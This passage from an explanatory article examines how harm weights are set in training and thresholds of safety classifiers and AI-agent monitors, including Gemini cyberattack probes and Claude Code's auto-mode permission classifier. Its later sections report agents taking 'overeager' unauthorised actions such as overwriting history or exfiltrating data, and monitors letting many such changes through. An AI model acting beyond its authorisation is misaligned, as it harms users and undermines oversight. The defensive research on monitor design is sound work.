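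Weighting afterwards had the lower weighted loss in every row, and its worst run beat the best run of weighted training in every row except infiltration. For pneumonia, it was ahead at every epoch (one pass through the training data), and both methods peaked within the first ten of 40 epochs, so stopping too early can't explain the gap.

Training without weights improved decisions much less than it improved the loss. On CIFAR-10 the loss was 27% lower without weights, but utility rose only from 0.988 to 0.989. The network was already nearly perfect, so better probabilities rarely changed its answer. The largest relative gain in utility was about 6%, on pneumonia.

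When Autor and colleagues left the ordinary networks' pneumonia scores uncorrected, those networks did worse than either method, and clearly worse than weighted training on both measures. A developer who hears that weighting backfires and deletes the weights, but keeps the old threshold, would therefore end up with a worse classifier.

### Did the weighted networks really learn less?

The experiments show that weighting afterwards works better on these tasks, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation. A weighted loss depends on calibration as well as ranking quality, and Autor and colleagues compared the weighted networks' raw scores with the ordinary networks' corrected scores. If the weighted networks ranked the images just as well but were overconfident, they would still do worse on this measure, and recalibrating them on held-out data might close part of the gap. The small differences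 in utility are consistent with this.

Weighting may also weaken learning by adding noise. Only about 190 of the roughly 64,000 X-rays used for training showed pneumonia. Giving each of them a weight of 99 reduces the effective sample size to about 3,500, so the weighted networks learned from a much noisier average. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They object that ordinary training would then do better even without the correction, which isn't what they found, but I don't think that would follow.

 

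Uncorrected scores estimate a different quantity, so they would do badly on the weighted loss even if they were precise. The theorem of Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues also supports plain estimation for models that can express the true probabilities, and it doesn't rely on an argument about incentives.

Weighting may do less damage in two-class problems. In earlier work on separating pneumonia from everything else, three of the four authors found differences statistically significant but too small to matter much. Autor and colleagues conclude that the damage grows with the complexity of the task. A classifier that only separates harmful from harmless text resembles the two-class case, while one that names the kind of harm, with a heavy weight on a category such as weapons, is closer to the X-ray experiment. For the second kind, the evidence favours training without weights and multiplying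 by severity afterwards.

The experiments also used one fixed weight per class. They didn't test weights that vary with the severity of each example, though the theoretical case for those is stronger. Autor was still presenting the argument unchanged in February 2026. By early December, nobody appears to have published a reply or repeated the comparison on a language model.

### Weights that fade during training

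Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting can fade when training goes on for a long time. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, with 17 weightings from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early on, the weights clearly affected the share of test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that share no longer had any clear relation to the weights.

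The networks also came to label individual images similarly. On average, networks trained with 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label. Networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which smooths out some randomness, but the comparison still suggests that a 256-fold weight mattered no more than the random starting point.

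This happens because a large network can classify every training example correctly. If a model must make some mistakes, weighting moves them to the examples with lower weights, as it did for the monitor with one clue. Weighting can't do this when the network makes no mistakes on its training data. The same is true when some labels are wrong, because the network memorises those too. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, the weights still had little effect.

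Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out the mathematics. Once a network has separated its training data, gradient descent keeps lowering the loss by making the parameters larger, which pushes every score further towards 0 or 1. For an example with weight *w*, the loss is then roughly

*w* · e^(−*rm*),

where *r* is the overall size of the parameters and *m* is the example's margin, or distance from the boundary between the classes. The weight multiplies the loss by a constant, but the exponential term keeps shrinking, and it shrinks fastest for examples far from the boundary.

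Suppose a petty example has a weight of 1 and a margin of 1, and a grave example has a weight of 99 and a margin of 2. At *r* = 1 the grave example's loss is about 36 times the petty one's, so it dominates training. The two losses are equal at *r* = 4.6, and at *r* = 10 the petty example's loss is more than 200 times the grave one's. As *r* keeps growing, the examples nearest the boundary determine its position, whatever their weights. For a linear classifier, Xu and colleagues prove that the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, just as it would without weights. They prove a similar result for certain neural networks with very weak regularisation. The proof allows a different weight for every example, so severity weights can lose their effect in the same way as class weights.

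The weights' effect can take a very long time to fade. In the linear case, the upper bound on the boundary's distance from its final position shrinks only in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of training steps. Halving the bound reached after a thousand steps means training for a million. Until the effect fades, the weights influence how fast the boundary moves and what the classifier does if training stops. If the classes overlap in the training data, so that no boundary separates them, the weights permanently influence what the classifier learns from the overlapping part.

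### What a half-faded weight does to the threshold

When a weight loses most of its effect, the operator may not notice. Someone who trains with a harm weight of 99 and flags everything above 0.5 expects the classifier to treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but it would treat them as nearly equal. Converting the scores back to probabilities with the usual formula doesn't help, because the formula assumes the weight had its full effect. It would convert a score of 0.5 to 1%, even if half of the items with that score were harmful.

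The operator can check this on held-out data with the right base rate. If 1% of the items that score about 0.5 are harmful, the full weight of 99 still applies. If 5% are harmful, the effective weight is 19.

Weights applied after training act on finished scores, so their effect can't fade, but long training can undermine them too. Byrd and Lipton note that a network's probabilities on new data can get worse even while its error rate is falling. A threshold of 1% means little if the network scores nearly everything at 0.001 or 0.999. Whichever method developers use, they need to recalibrate the scores on examples that the network did not train on.

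### Which corrections survive

Stopping training early and L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, both preserve some of the effect of the weights because they keep *r* from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the size of the parameters, and Byrd and Lipton found that it didn't preserve the effect. But relying on L2 makes the strength of the harm weight depend on an unrelated setting. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the right amount of regularisation for a given weight, and there is no general answer.

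Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weakening of weights to the exponential in the loss rather than the size of the network. They replace it with a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/(*rm*) for examples on the correct side of the boundary. In the example above, the grave command's loss is then 49.5 times the petty one's at every value of *r*, so its weight keeps its effect. They tested the new loss on images of cats and dogs in a ratio of ten to one and on a set of celebrity photographs, training the networks until they fitted every training example. Weights made little difference with cross-entropy but consistently helped with the new loss, which gave up to 9% higher accuracy.

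The weights that worked best were larger than the imbalance alone would suggest. In their theoretical setting, a ten-to-one imbalance calls for a weight of around 1,000, the cube of the ratio. The more usual advice is to make weights less extreme. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes a method that raises them to a power between 0 and 1 to make training more stable. At a power of one half, a weight of 99 becomes about 10. The right power depends on the loss and the model, and neither rule gives developers a way to translate a judgement about harm into a number.

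Other methods change the log-odds during training instead of weighting the loss. Wang and colleagues point out that the effect of adding a constant to the log-odds fades without regularisation or early stopping, because adding a constant inside an exponential is the same as multiplying the exponential by a constant. Multiplying the log-odds by a constant has a lasting effect.

Removing examples from the training set can change what a network learns even when weighting the loss doesn't. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog images, the network's predictions shifted towards the class that remained common, and weighting the loss didn't shift them back. Wang and colleagues also found that discarding examples until the classes were balanced was a strong baseline. In theory, sampling and weighting are interchangeable when data are unlimited. Their effects differ here because an example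 can still hold the decision boundary in place when its weight is tiny, but not when it has been discarded.

### Linear probes and last layers

Safety probes are a different case, because a linear model with plenty of training data often can't separate it. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study networks in which only the final linear layer is retrained. They find that weighting still works there, but that the best weight depends on the ratio of parameters to examples. They call this ratio δ. If a share π of the examples belongs to the rarer class, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

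(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ).

The part before the plus sign is the usual correction for rarity, and the rest compensates for having limited data. Suppose a probe takes 4,096 activations as input and 5% of its examples are harmful, so the usual weight is 19. With a million examples the formula gives 19.8, but with 50,000 it gives about 101. With 40,000 or fewer, no weight is large enough to equalise the error rates.

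Stromberg and colleagues derive the formula for squared loss and idealised data, and it is designed to equalise error rates rather than minimise harm, so these numbers are unsuitable for direct use in a safety probe. In their tests on real photographs, smaller retraining sets also needed heavier weights, as in the theory. Their theory also finds that weighting beats discarding examples, especially when data are scarce. The advice is the opposite for networks that can fit all their training data. A developer can tell which advice applies by checking whether the probe still makes mistakes on its training data.

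### Fine-tuned language models

A language model with billions of parameters can probably fit most safety datasets perfectly, but fine-tuning usually stops long before the effect of the loss weights has faded. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, a small language model from 2018, on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Byrd and Lipton used a simpler training procedure than most developers do, so the exact timing may differ in practice.

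Training is similarly brief in recent practice. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) describes classifiers trained with class weights for one to three epochs, on data where the most common class was 225 times as frequent as the rarest. Most of the models could stop sooner if their results stopped improving. The weights almost certainly still affect such a classifier, but the size of the effect depends on when training stopped. This is a good reason to measure the threshold rather than trust the intended weight.

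Work on detecting polarising text gives similar evidence. In *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026), removing the class weights lowered macro-F1, the average of F1 over the classes, from 0.803 to 0.721 on English text, because the models began to predict the common class almost everywhere. Autor and colleagues would expect this when scores are left uncorrected, and the result doesn't show what a lower threshold alone would have achieved. *Multilingual Polarization Detection Using Transformer-Based Models with Class Weighting and Threshold Tuning* (2026) combined class weights with threshold tuning. Even after training with weights as high as 48, tuning a separate threshold for each label raised macro-F1 by between 0.9 and 6 points, so weights based on how rare a label is had not put the cut-off in the best place.

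Larger models also handle rare classes poorly. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on a full, unbalanced dataset assigned the most common level, "low", in over 90% of test cases. Cutting the data to 111 examples per level improved macro-F1 for every model. This fits Byrd and Lipton's advice to change the data, but discarding most of the "low" examples also loses information that correcting the threshold instead could have kept.

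*Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026) did find a benefit from weighting by severity. It fine-tuned small language models to write medical text and gave critical cases more weight. For every model, at least one of three weightings beat plain cross-entropy. However, picking the best of three gives weighting some advantage by chance, and writing text is a different task from scoring it. The weights were also much milder than the 99 to 1 that Autor and colleagues found harmful, since the strongest setting counted critical cases seven times as much as non-critical ones.

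## Experiments in which severity weighting helped

Severity weighting has sharply reduced serious errors in some experiments. In one, a system that predicts trouble for a moving robot failed to predict 1.5% of near misses, down from 15%. In another, an evaluator that checks a web agent's clicks approved deceptive ones about a third as often. But an operator can also make any classifier miss fewer cases by lowering its threshold so that it flags more. Weighted training improves on that only if it catches more serious cases at the same false-positive rate, and neither experiment measured this.

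### Predicting a robot's near misses

In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Rifa Ferzana trained models to predict whether a wheeled robot would fail in the next five seconds. The robot made 2,000 simulated trips across an arena 20 metres square with eight obstacles. Straying more than three metres from the direct route had a severity score *c* of 1, coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle a score of 5, and a collision a score of 25. Each example had a weight of 1 + λ*c*, with λ set to 2, so a near miss counted 11 times as much as an uneventful moment. The robot never hit anything on these trips, so near misses were the worst events in the data.

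The table shows the results for logistic regression. The first row is the baseline, which weights failures only to make up for their rarity. The last column gives the total cost of the failures the model missed.

| Method | Recall on near misses | False-positive rate | Missed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced classes** | 0.851 | 0.143 | 1,940 |
| **Standard model, threshold moved** | 0.918 | 0.237 | 1,044 |
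| **Fixed severity weights** | 0.985 | 0.333 | 313 |
| **Adaptive severity weights** | 0.998 | 0.499 | 82 |

Fixed severity weights cut the missed cost by a factor of six but more than doubled the false-positive rate. AUROC fell slightly, from 0.943 to 0.934, so the weighted model was a little worse at telling failures in general from normal driving. Much of the extra recall probably came from flagging more examples. Balancing the classes gave a failure about 1.3 times the weight of a normal example, whereas the severity weights gave it about seven times on average. The larger weight would make almost any model flag more at a threshold of 0.5, even if every failure were equally severe.

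Weighting may also have improved the ranking of near misses, which AUROC wouldn't show because it counts near misses and detours equally. Each round of testing included about 2,300 of each. The missed costs imply that the model with the moved threshold missed about 190 near misses and 100 detours, while the severity-weighted model missed about 35 and 140. Lowering a threshold can never make a model miss more detours, so the weights seem to have moved near misses up the ranking at the expense of detours, as severity weights should in theory. These counts are based on rounded figures, though, and don't quite fit the overall recall that Ferzana reports.

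It is also unclear how well the standard model would have done at a false-positive rate of 0.333. Between the first two rows of the table, recall on near misses rises by 0.067 while the false-positive rate rises by 0.094. If recall kept rising at that pace, it would reach about 0.986, which would match the weighted model. Lowering a threshold usually brings diminishing returns, so the standard model would probably have fallen somewhat short of that.

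Compared with balanced classes, fixed severity weights reduced missed cost by about 1,630 units in each round of testing but added about 1,140 false alarms. The extra false alarms are worthwhile if each is less than about 1.4 times as bad as a detour. However, Ferzana kept only about one in nine of the normal moments. On the full data there would be about nine times as many false alarms, and they would be worthwhile only if each were less than about a sixth as bad as a detour.

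### What the matched comparison tested

Ferzana also tried adaptive weights, which depend on the robot's situation as well as the kind of failure. They grow when the robot is moving fast, close to an obstacle or getting unreliable sensor readings. A near miss has a weight of 8.5 when these risks are all zero and 121 when they are all at their maximum.

In the table, adaptive weights have a much lower missed cost than fixed ones (82 versus 313), but the difference shrank from 231 to 12 when Ferzana compared the two at the same false-positive rate. Ferzana trained each model on 80% of the training trips, used the other 20% to choose a threshold that gave the target false-positive rate, and froze that threshold before testing on new trips. At a false-positive rate of about 0.333, adaptive weights had a recall on near misses of 0.986 and a missed cost of 306, compared with 0.984 and 318 for fixed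 weights.

Ferzana acknowledges that nearly all of the apparent advantage came from flagging more. But both models compared had severity weights. Ferzana did not run the same test on a weighted and an unweighted model, so the result doesn't show whether weighting works better than moving the threshold.

Severity weighting reduced missed cost by much less in stronger models than in logistic regression, though the reductions were large in proportion. Gradient boosting already caught 99.8% of near misses without weighting, and weighting lowered its missed cost from 24 to 7. For a neural network, missed cost fell from 124 to 56.

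To test the highest cost level, Ferzana made the simulated robot more reckless, and 108 of another 600 trips ended in a collision. Fixed weights raised recall on collisions from 0.850 to 0.966 but also raised the false-positive rate from 0.235 to 0.413. Adaptive weights raised recall to 0.984 but flagged 80% of harmless moments, which would make the warnings useless for most purposes.

Weighting also helped a stronger model on sensor readings from a real robot. Sharp right turns, which the robot made to avoid obstacles, stood in for severe events. Recall on these turns rose from 0.679 to 1.000 for logistic regression and from 0.852 to 0.990 for a random forest. However, the study gives no false-positive rates for this experiment. The examples were also overlapping stretches of one continuous drive, so some test examples may have been nearly identical to training examples.

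### Stopping a web agent from clicking the wrong thing

Web pages often contain elements designed to mislead people, such as fake download buttons, and these also mislead AI agents. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator to check an agent's clicks before they happen. The evaluator receives a screenshot, the task and the position of the proposed click. It classifies the click as legitimate, ineffective or deceptive, and outputs a confidence score γ between 0 and 1. The agent goes ahead only if the evaluator classifies the click as legitimate.

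The evaluator learns by reinforcement learning. It produces judgements, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded judgements more likely. The reward is

- γ if the judgement is right;
- −α · ω · γ if it is wrong.

Here α adjusts the penalty according to how ambiguous the click is, and ω is the severity weight. Rejecting a legitimate click has a weight of 1, and approving a deceptive one has a weight of 10. Misjudging a click on an empty part of the page has a weight between 1 and 2.

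This reward implies a threshold for rejecting clicks. Suppose α is 1, the confidence is fixed and the evaluator chooses only between "legitimate" and "deceptive". If it calls a deceptive click legitimate, it gets −10 instead of +1, a difference of 11. If it calls a legitimate click deceptive, it gets −1 instead of +1, a difference of 2. By Elkan's rule, the evaluator should reject any click with more than a 2/13, or 15%, chance of being deceptive. With a severity weight of 1 for both errors, the threshold would be 50%. So the severity term would lead the evaluator to reject more clicks even if it learned nothing new about deception.

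When Zhang and colleagues removed the severity term, the evaluator's fatal error rate (how often it approved a deceptive click) rose from 9.75% to 27.53%. They did not hold false alarms fixed or report how often the evaluator rejected legitimate clicks. Its "pass" rate, which seems to be the share of judgements that were right, fell from 55.9% to 51.4%. If so, the severity term also improved overall accuracy, which extra caution alone might not have done.

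Another result from the same experiment makes the severity term look less important. A simpler reward, based only on confidence and also without a severity term, had a fatal error rate of 12.37% and a pass rate of 55.3%. The full formula's fatal error rate was only 2.6 percentage points lower. The much larger rise, to 27.53%, came from removing the severity term while keeping the other adjustments, so it may partly reflect how those adjustments behave on their own.

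Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained evaluator with an agent on 200 tasks. The agent completed 28% of the tasks, up from 6.5%, but failed 5.5% by clicking on deceptive elements, up from 2%. The rise in deceptions is misleading because the original agent rarely clicked on anything useful and so had few chances to be deceived. Among tasks that ended in either success or deception, the share that ended in deception fell from about 24% to 16%. Adding written advice based on the evaluator's past mistakes eliminated deceptions in this test and raised the completion rate to 33.5%.

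Reinforcement learning gives a practical reason to weight errors during training. The evaluator writes out a judgement, and the agent acts on it directly. The reward is linear in the evaluator's stated confidence, γ, so the evaluator does best by stating an extreme value, as it would under absolute error. An operator therefore can't rely on γ as a probability when setting a threshold, and raising the penalty for fatal errors is the simplest way to make the evaluator more cautious.

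### Predicting severity instead of weighting by it

Developers can also use severity labels without weighting anything. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rate the severity of harm in a reply, from level 0 (safe) to level 4. For example, if someone asks how to build a bomb, a reply discussing why bombs are illegal and destructive is much less severe than one giving step-by-step instructions with links to materials.

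With severity weights, a level 4 reply would have the same "harmful" label as a level 1 reply but count more in the loss. BingoGuard instead trains the model to predict the level, and every example counts equally. The operator can decide later how bad each level is and change those values without retraining.

Yin and colleagues trained BingoGuard to judge requests, judge replies and grade severity at the same time. According to the paper's abstract, severity levels significantly improve detection, but the paper's ablation, which removes one component at a time, does not support this. With the severity task, the average F1 on public sets of replies was 84.1, compared with 84.5 without it. The detection rate on Yin and colleagues' own test set was 79.2% with the task and 78.9% without it. A smaller model did very slightly better without the task on both measures. Less than 5% of the training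 examples involved grading severity, so a larger share might have had more effect.

Learning to grade severity was still useful, because the probability of harm was a poor substitute for it. BingoGuard's average probability of "unsafe" for harmful replies was above 0.9 at every severity level. The test set had several replies to each of 279 requests, and for 80 of those requests, ranking the replies by probability gave a different order from ranking them by severity. An operator who raised the threshold to catch only the most severe replies would therefore often flag the wrong ones.

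### A middle class for doubtful cases

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier with three classes, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". Controversial items count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The team trained some models on data with extra safe examples and others on data with extra unsafe ones, then labeled an item controversial if the models classified it differently.

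Changing the mix of classes mostly changes how readily a model flags content. In *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a safety classifier to a local linguistic context, the false-positive rate was 0.2% with the natural mix of classes and 1.7% with a balanced one, while other differences were small. Qwen3Guard's middle class, "controversial", contains items near the boundary between safe and unsafe rather than moderately severe harms. A mild insult that everyone considers a violation could be "unsafe", while an ambiguous request about explosives could be "controversial".

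The Qwen Team compared versions of its 4-billion-parameter model with and without the middle class. On seven sets of prompts, the average F1 was 85.8 without the class. With it, the average was 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode. The team's comparison used the better mode for each set, which raised the average to 89.4. All of the gain therefore came from choosing how strict to be on each set. The team didn't let the two-class model do the same by moving its threshold, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra class taught the model anything.

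### A test with the threshold adjusted

Ding and colleagues did make that adjustment when they tested FlexGuard, which scores content from 0 to 100 by severity. People had sorted the test items into five levels of severity. A strict policy flags the top four levels, a moderate policy the top three, and a loose policy the top two. The researchers tuned the threshold separately for each policy and each version of the model in the table, so flagging more can't explain the differences. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the three policies.

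| What the model learned from | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe and unsafe labels** | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| **Random scores, high for unsafe items and low for safe ones** | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| **Severity scores from a language model** | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| **Severity scores, then reinforcement learning** | 81.8 | 80.3 |

The second row shows that a numerical scale helps only when the numbers carry information about severity. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward falls as the predicted score moves away from the target. For an item with a target of 90, a prediction of 80 gets a reward of about 1.6 and a prediction of 10 gets about −1.6. When the reward covered only the kind of harm and not the score, average F1 fell to 69.7 on prompts and 65.8 on replies.

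This is strong evidence that severity labels can teach a model something that moving a threshold can't. Part of the gain may come from the grading instructions, since the language model that supplied the training scores used a scale with the same five levels as the test, while the safe and unsafe labels came from older datasets with other policies. Severity labels seem to matter most when the decision depends on severity. On public benchmarks where prompts are only classified as harmful or not, FlexGuard had no clear advantage, with an average F1 of 84.0 compared with BingoGuard's 84.4.

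Classifiers can also perform well without severity labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes safety classifiers trained with ordinary cross-entropy. After training, the developers set a separate threshold for each kind of content, favouring recall for high-risk categories. The larger classifier averaged an F1 of 92.1 on the seven sets of prompts, compared with 86.2 for the largest Qwen3Guard model in strict mode. The two models had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the loss.

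### When to expect a benefit

Severity weights made the most difference to logistic regression, which is too simple to learn everything that matters. The robot's inputs also made severity easy to detect, because they included its current distance from the nearest obstacle, and distance defines a near miss. On the web pages, the deceptive elements were on average more than twice as large as the correct ones. A monitor for a coding agent may have less information about severity, because a command to delete a database can look the same whether or not a backup exists. The severity weights in the web study and the fixed weights in the main robot experiment were fairly moderate, at around ten to one for the worst errors, compared with 99 to one in the X-ray experiments. In the separate collision test, fixed weights made a collision count 51 times as much as an uneventful moment.

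The web evaluator differs because it had no usable score to set a threshold on. A developer who trains a monitor by reinforcement learning has to assign a penalty to each error, and equal penalties are also a choice of harm weights. A developer whose classifier produces scores can test weighting directly by lowering the unweighted model's threshold until its false-positive rate matches the weighted model's, then comparing the two models' recall at each level of severity.

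## Where deployed classifiers and monitors put their weights

Developers who have published details of their safety systems rarely put harm weights in the training loss. Instead, they use the weights to set thresholds and choose between finished models, or they write their priorities into instructions. Some published weights initially seem backwards. For example, one Google DeepMind team weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

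### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. As Gemini processes a prompt, it computes a list of activations for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe takes these from one layer in the middle of the network, gives each token a score and combines the scores into one for the whole prompt. The simplest probe averages them. The probe the team selected for further tests takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a short harmful passage still stands out in a long prompt. Because Gemini computes the activations anyway, the probe adds less than one ten-thousandth of the computation a language model would need to check the prompt. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

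The training loss is unweighted cross-entropy. The team applies harm weights afterwards, when it picks the threshold with the lowest weighted error on held-out validation data.

| Kind of error | Weight |
|---|---|
| **Flagging ordinary traffic** | 50 |
| **Missing an attack** | 5 |
| **Flagging a harmless security question** | 2 |

The published totals fit a weighted average of the mean error rates in each group, with weights of 50 for ordinary traffic, 2 for harmless security questions and 5 for attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 0.5% of ordinary traffic and 16.9% of harmless security questions, such as how the attackers in the 2017 Equifax breach got in. It missed 11.5% of attacks. Its weighted error was (50 × 0.5 + 2 × 16.9 + 5 × 11.5)/57, or 2.04%.

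The heavy weight on ordinary traffic makes sense because the weights multiply error rates, not numbers of mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier base-rate example, that 100 of every million prompts are attacks. Raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point flags about 10,000 more harmless prompts, while raising the miss rate by one point lets one more attack through. With weights of 50 and 5, those 10,000 false alarms count as much as ten missed attacks, so each missed attack still counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues say they chose the weights because attacks are rare and because they want almost never to flag ordinary prompts. They accept occasional false alarms on security questions, which are presumably a small part of traffic. If security questions were a twenty-fifth as common as ordinary prompts, weights of 2 for security questions and 50 for ordinary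 prompts would make every false alarm count equally.

Kramár and colleagues also used the weights to select models. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted validation error. They also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. That search used an earlier set of weights, which counted false alarms on ordinary traffic 50 times as heavily as misses.

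Choosing the design mattered more than choosing the starting point. Picking the best of 100 starting points reduced weighted error by a median of 0.3 percentage points. With a typical starting point, the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the simplest linear probe. A developer can therefore reduce weighted error substantially by using harm weights to select among models that differ in what they have learned, without putting the weights in the loss.

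However, the weight of 2 did not affect the thresholds, because the validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks. The probes did train on harmless security questions, but every training example counted equally. The weight therefore affected only the final comparison between methods.

### One weight changed the ranking

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1 and later raised it to 5. They published both sets of results, and the table shows them for three of the classifiers. The standard attention probe is an older design that learns which tokens to emphasise. Weighted errors are comparable only between rows with the same weight on misses.

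| Classifier | Weight on misses | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selected probe** | 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| **Standard attention probe** | 5 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 5 | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| **Selected probe** | 1 | 0.2% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 0.88% |
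| **Standard attention probe** | 1 | 0.1% | 19.5% | 92.2% | 0.94% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 1 | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 1.32% |

With the lower weight, the selected probe flagged less than a third as many ordinary prompts but missed about twice as many short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust, so its errors stayed the same, but it fell from first place to eighth because catching attacks now counted for less. The standard attention probe came third despite missing 92% of attacks in very long prompts, so a team that looked only at the weighted total might have deployed it.

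Kramár and colleagues changed the weight to 5 because they found the miss rates extremely high. This seems sensible, but it means they chose the weight partly by its effect on the results. The differences among the leading methods were also small compared with the margins of error.

The probe worked best when paired with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pair had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

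### Two stages in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode also has a quick first check and a slower second one. The first stage is instructed to lean towards blocking and gives a one-word verdict on each command. If it flags a command, the same model reviews it with step-by-step reasoning. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers this review, so under Elkan's rule the threshold should be much lower there than in the second stage, where a false alarm blocks the agent.

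The auto mode error rates given earlier are for both stages together, but Anthropic also reports rates for the first stage alone. The 52 dangerous commands in its test were "overeager", meaning that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The last two columns apply the rates to the example of a million actions, 100 of them harmful.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Harmless actions blocked per million | Harmful actions missed per million |
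|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 85,000 | 7 |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 4,000 | 17 |

The second stage removes about 81,000 false alarms and lets through about ten more harmful actions, or one for every 7,800 false alarms removed. If a missed harmful action loses 1,800 minutes and any block loses one, as assumed earlier, the second stage saves about 81,000 minutes and loses about 18,700. It would lose more time than it saves if more than about one action in 2,300 were harmful. These estimates are rough because the rise in misses from 6.6% to 17% comes from only about five of the 52 commands. Misses also rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

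Some false alarms are more disruptive than others. After most blocks, the agent tries another way, but after three in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user. At the first stage's false-positive rate of 8.5%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%. Long unattended jobs would therefore be nearly impossible with the first stage alone.

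In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Training the classifier to treat overwriting history as serious wouldn't fix this, because it already does. A rule based on expected harm could still help by requiring clearer consent for more destructive actions. Anthropic tried to solve the problem by changing the prompt, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

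By August 2026, Anthropic had added "hard denies", which it describes as actions the classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. They include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. In Elkan's terms, this sets the cost of a miss so high that no level of apparent consent is enough for approval.

Customers add their own limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use auto mode. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands outright. At Garner Health, a platform engineering manager stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people, and teams with sensitive intellectual property adjusted its prompts to be more or less permissive. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns auto mode off when working on production systems and checks each action by hand. None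 of these companies had to retrain a model, and each could act on information about its own business that Anthropic doesn't have.

### Auto mode compared with people

Auto mode mainly replaces a person clicking "approve", so its 17% miss rate should be judged against how often people miss dangerous actions. Anthropic ran a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what was being measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

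Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The gap is too large to be chance, but it may overstate the difference in real use, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also reports no false-positive rate for the testers or for auto mode in this experiment. Users approve 97% of requests in normal use, which suggests that they often approve without checking, though most of those requests were probably harmless.

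The testers also got worse as they saw more requests, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A fixed weight for each type of error doesn't account for this decline. When people review the flags, a false alarm wastes a minute and also makes the next real danger easier to miss. Teams with human reviewers therefore have another reason to weight false alarms heavily, besides the large number of harmless items.

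### Whether misses rise with the stakes

A monitor could catch small problems and miss large ones, and its average miss rate would not show this. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode while varying how much damage an action could do. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as clearing up old computing jobs, and defined in advance which items it was allowed to change. It attempted 253 changes on simulated systems.

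Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised changes. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues chose tasks in which permitted and forbidden targets looked alike. The miss rate did not rise with the stakes. It was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a broad group. The rate was also lower for requests involving production systems and shared resources than for those involving development systems, as the table shows.

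| Setting | Unauthorised changes allowed | Authorised changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower impact** | 59 of 67 (88.1%) | 6 of 65 (9.2%) |
| **Higher impact** | 56 of 75 (74.7%) | 16 of 46 (34.8%) |

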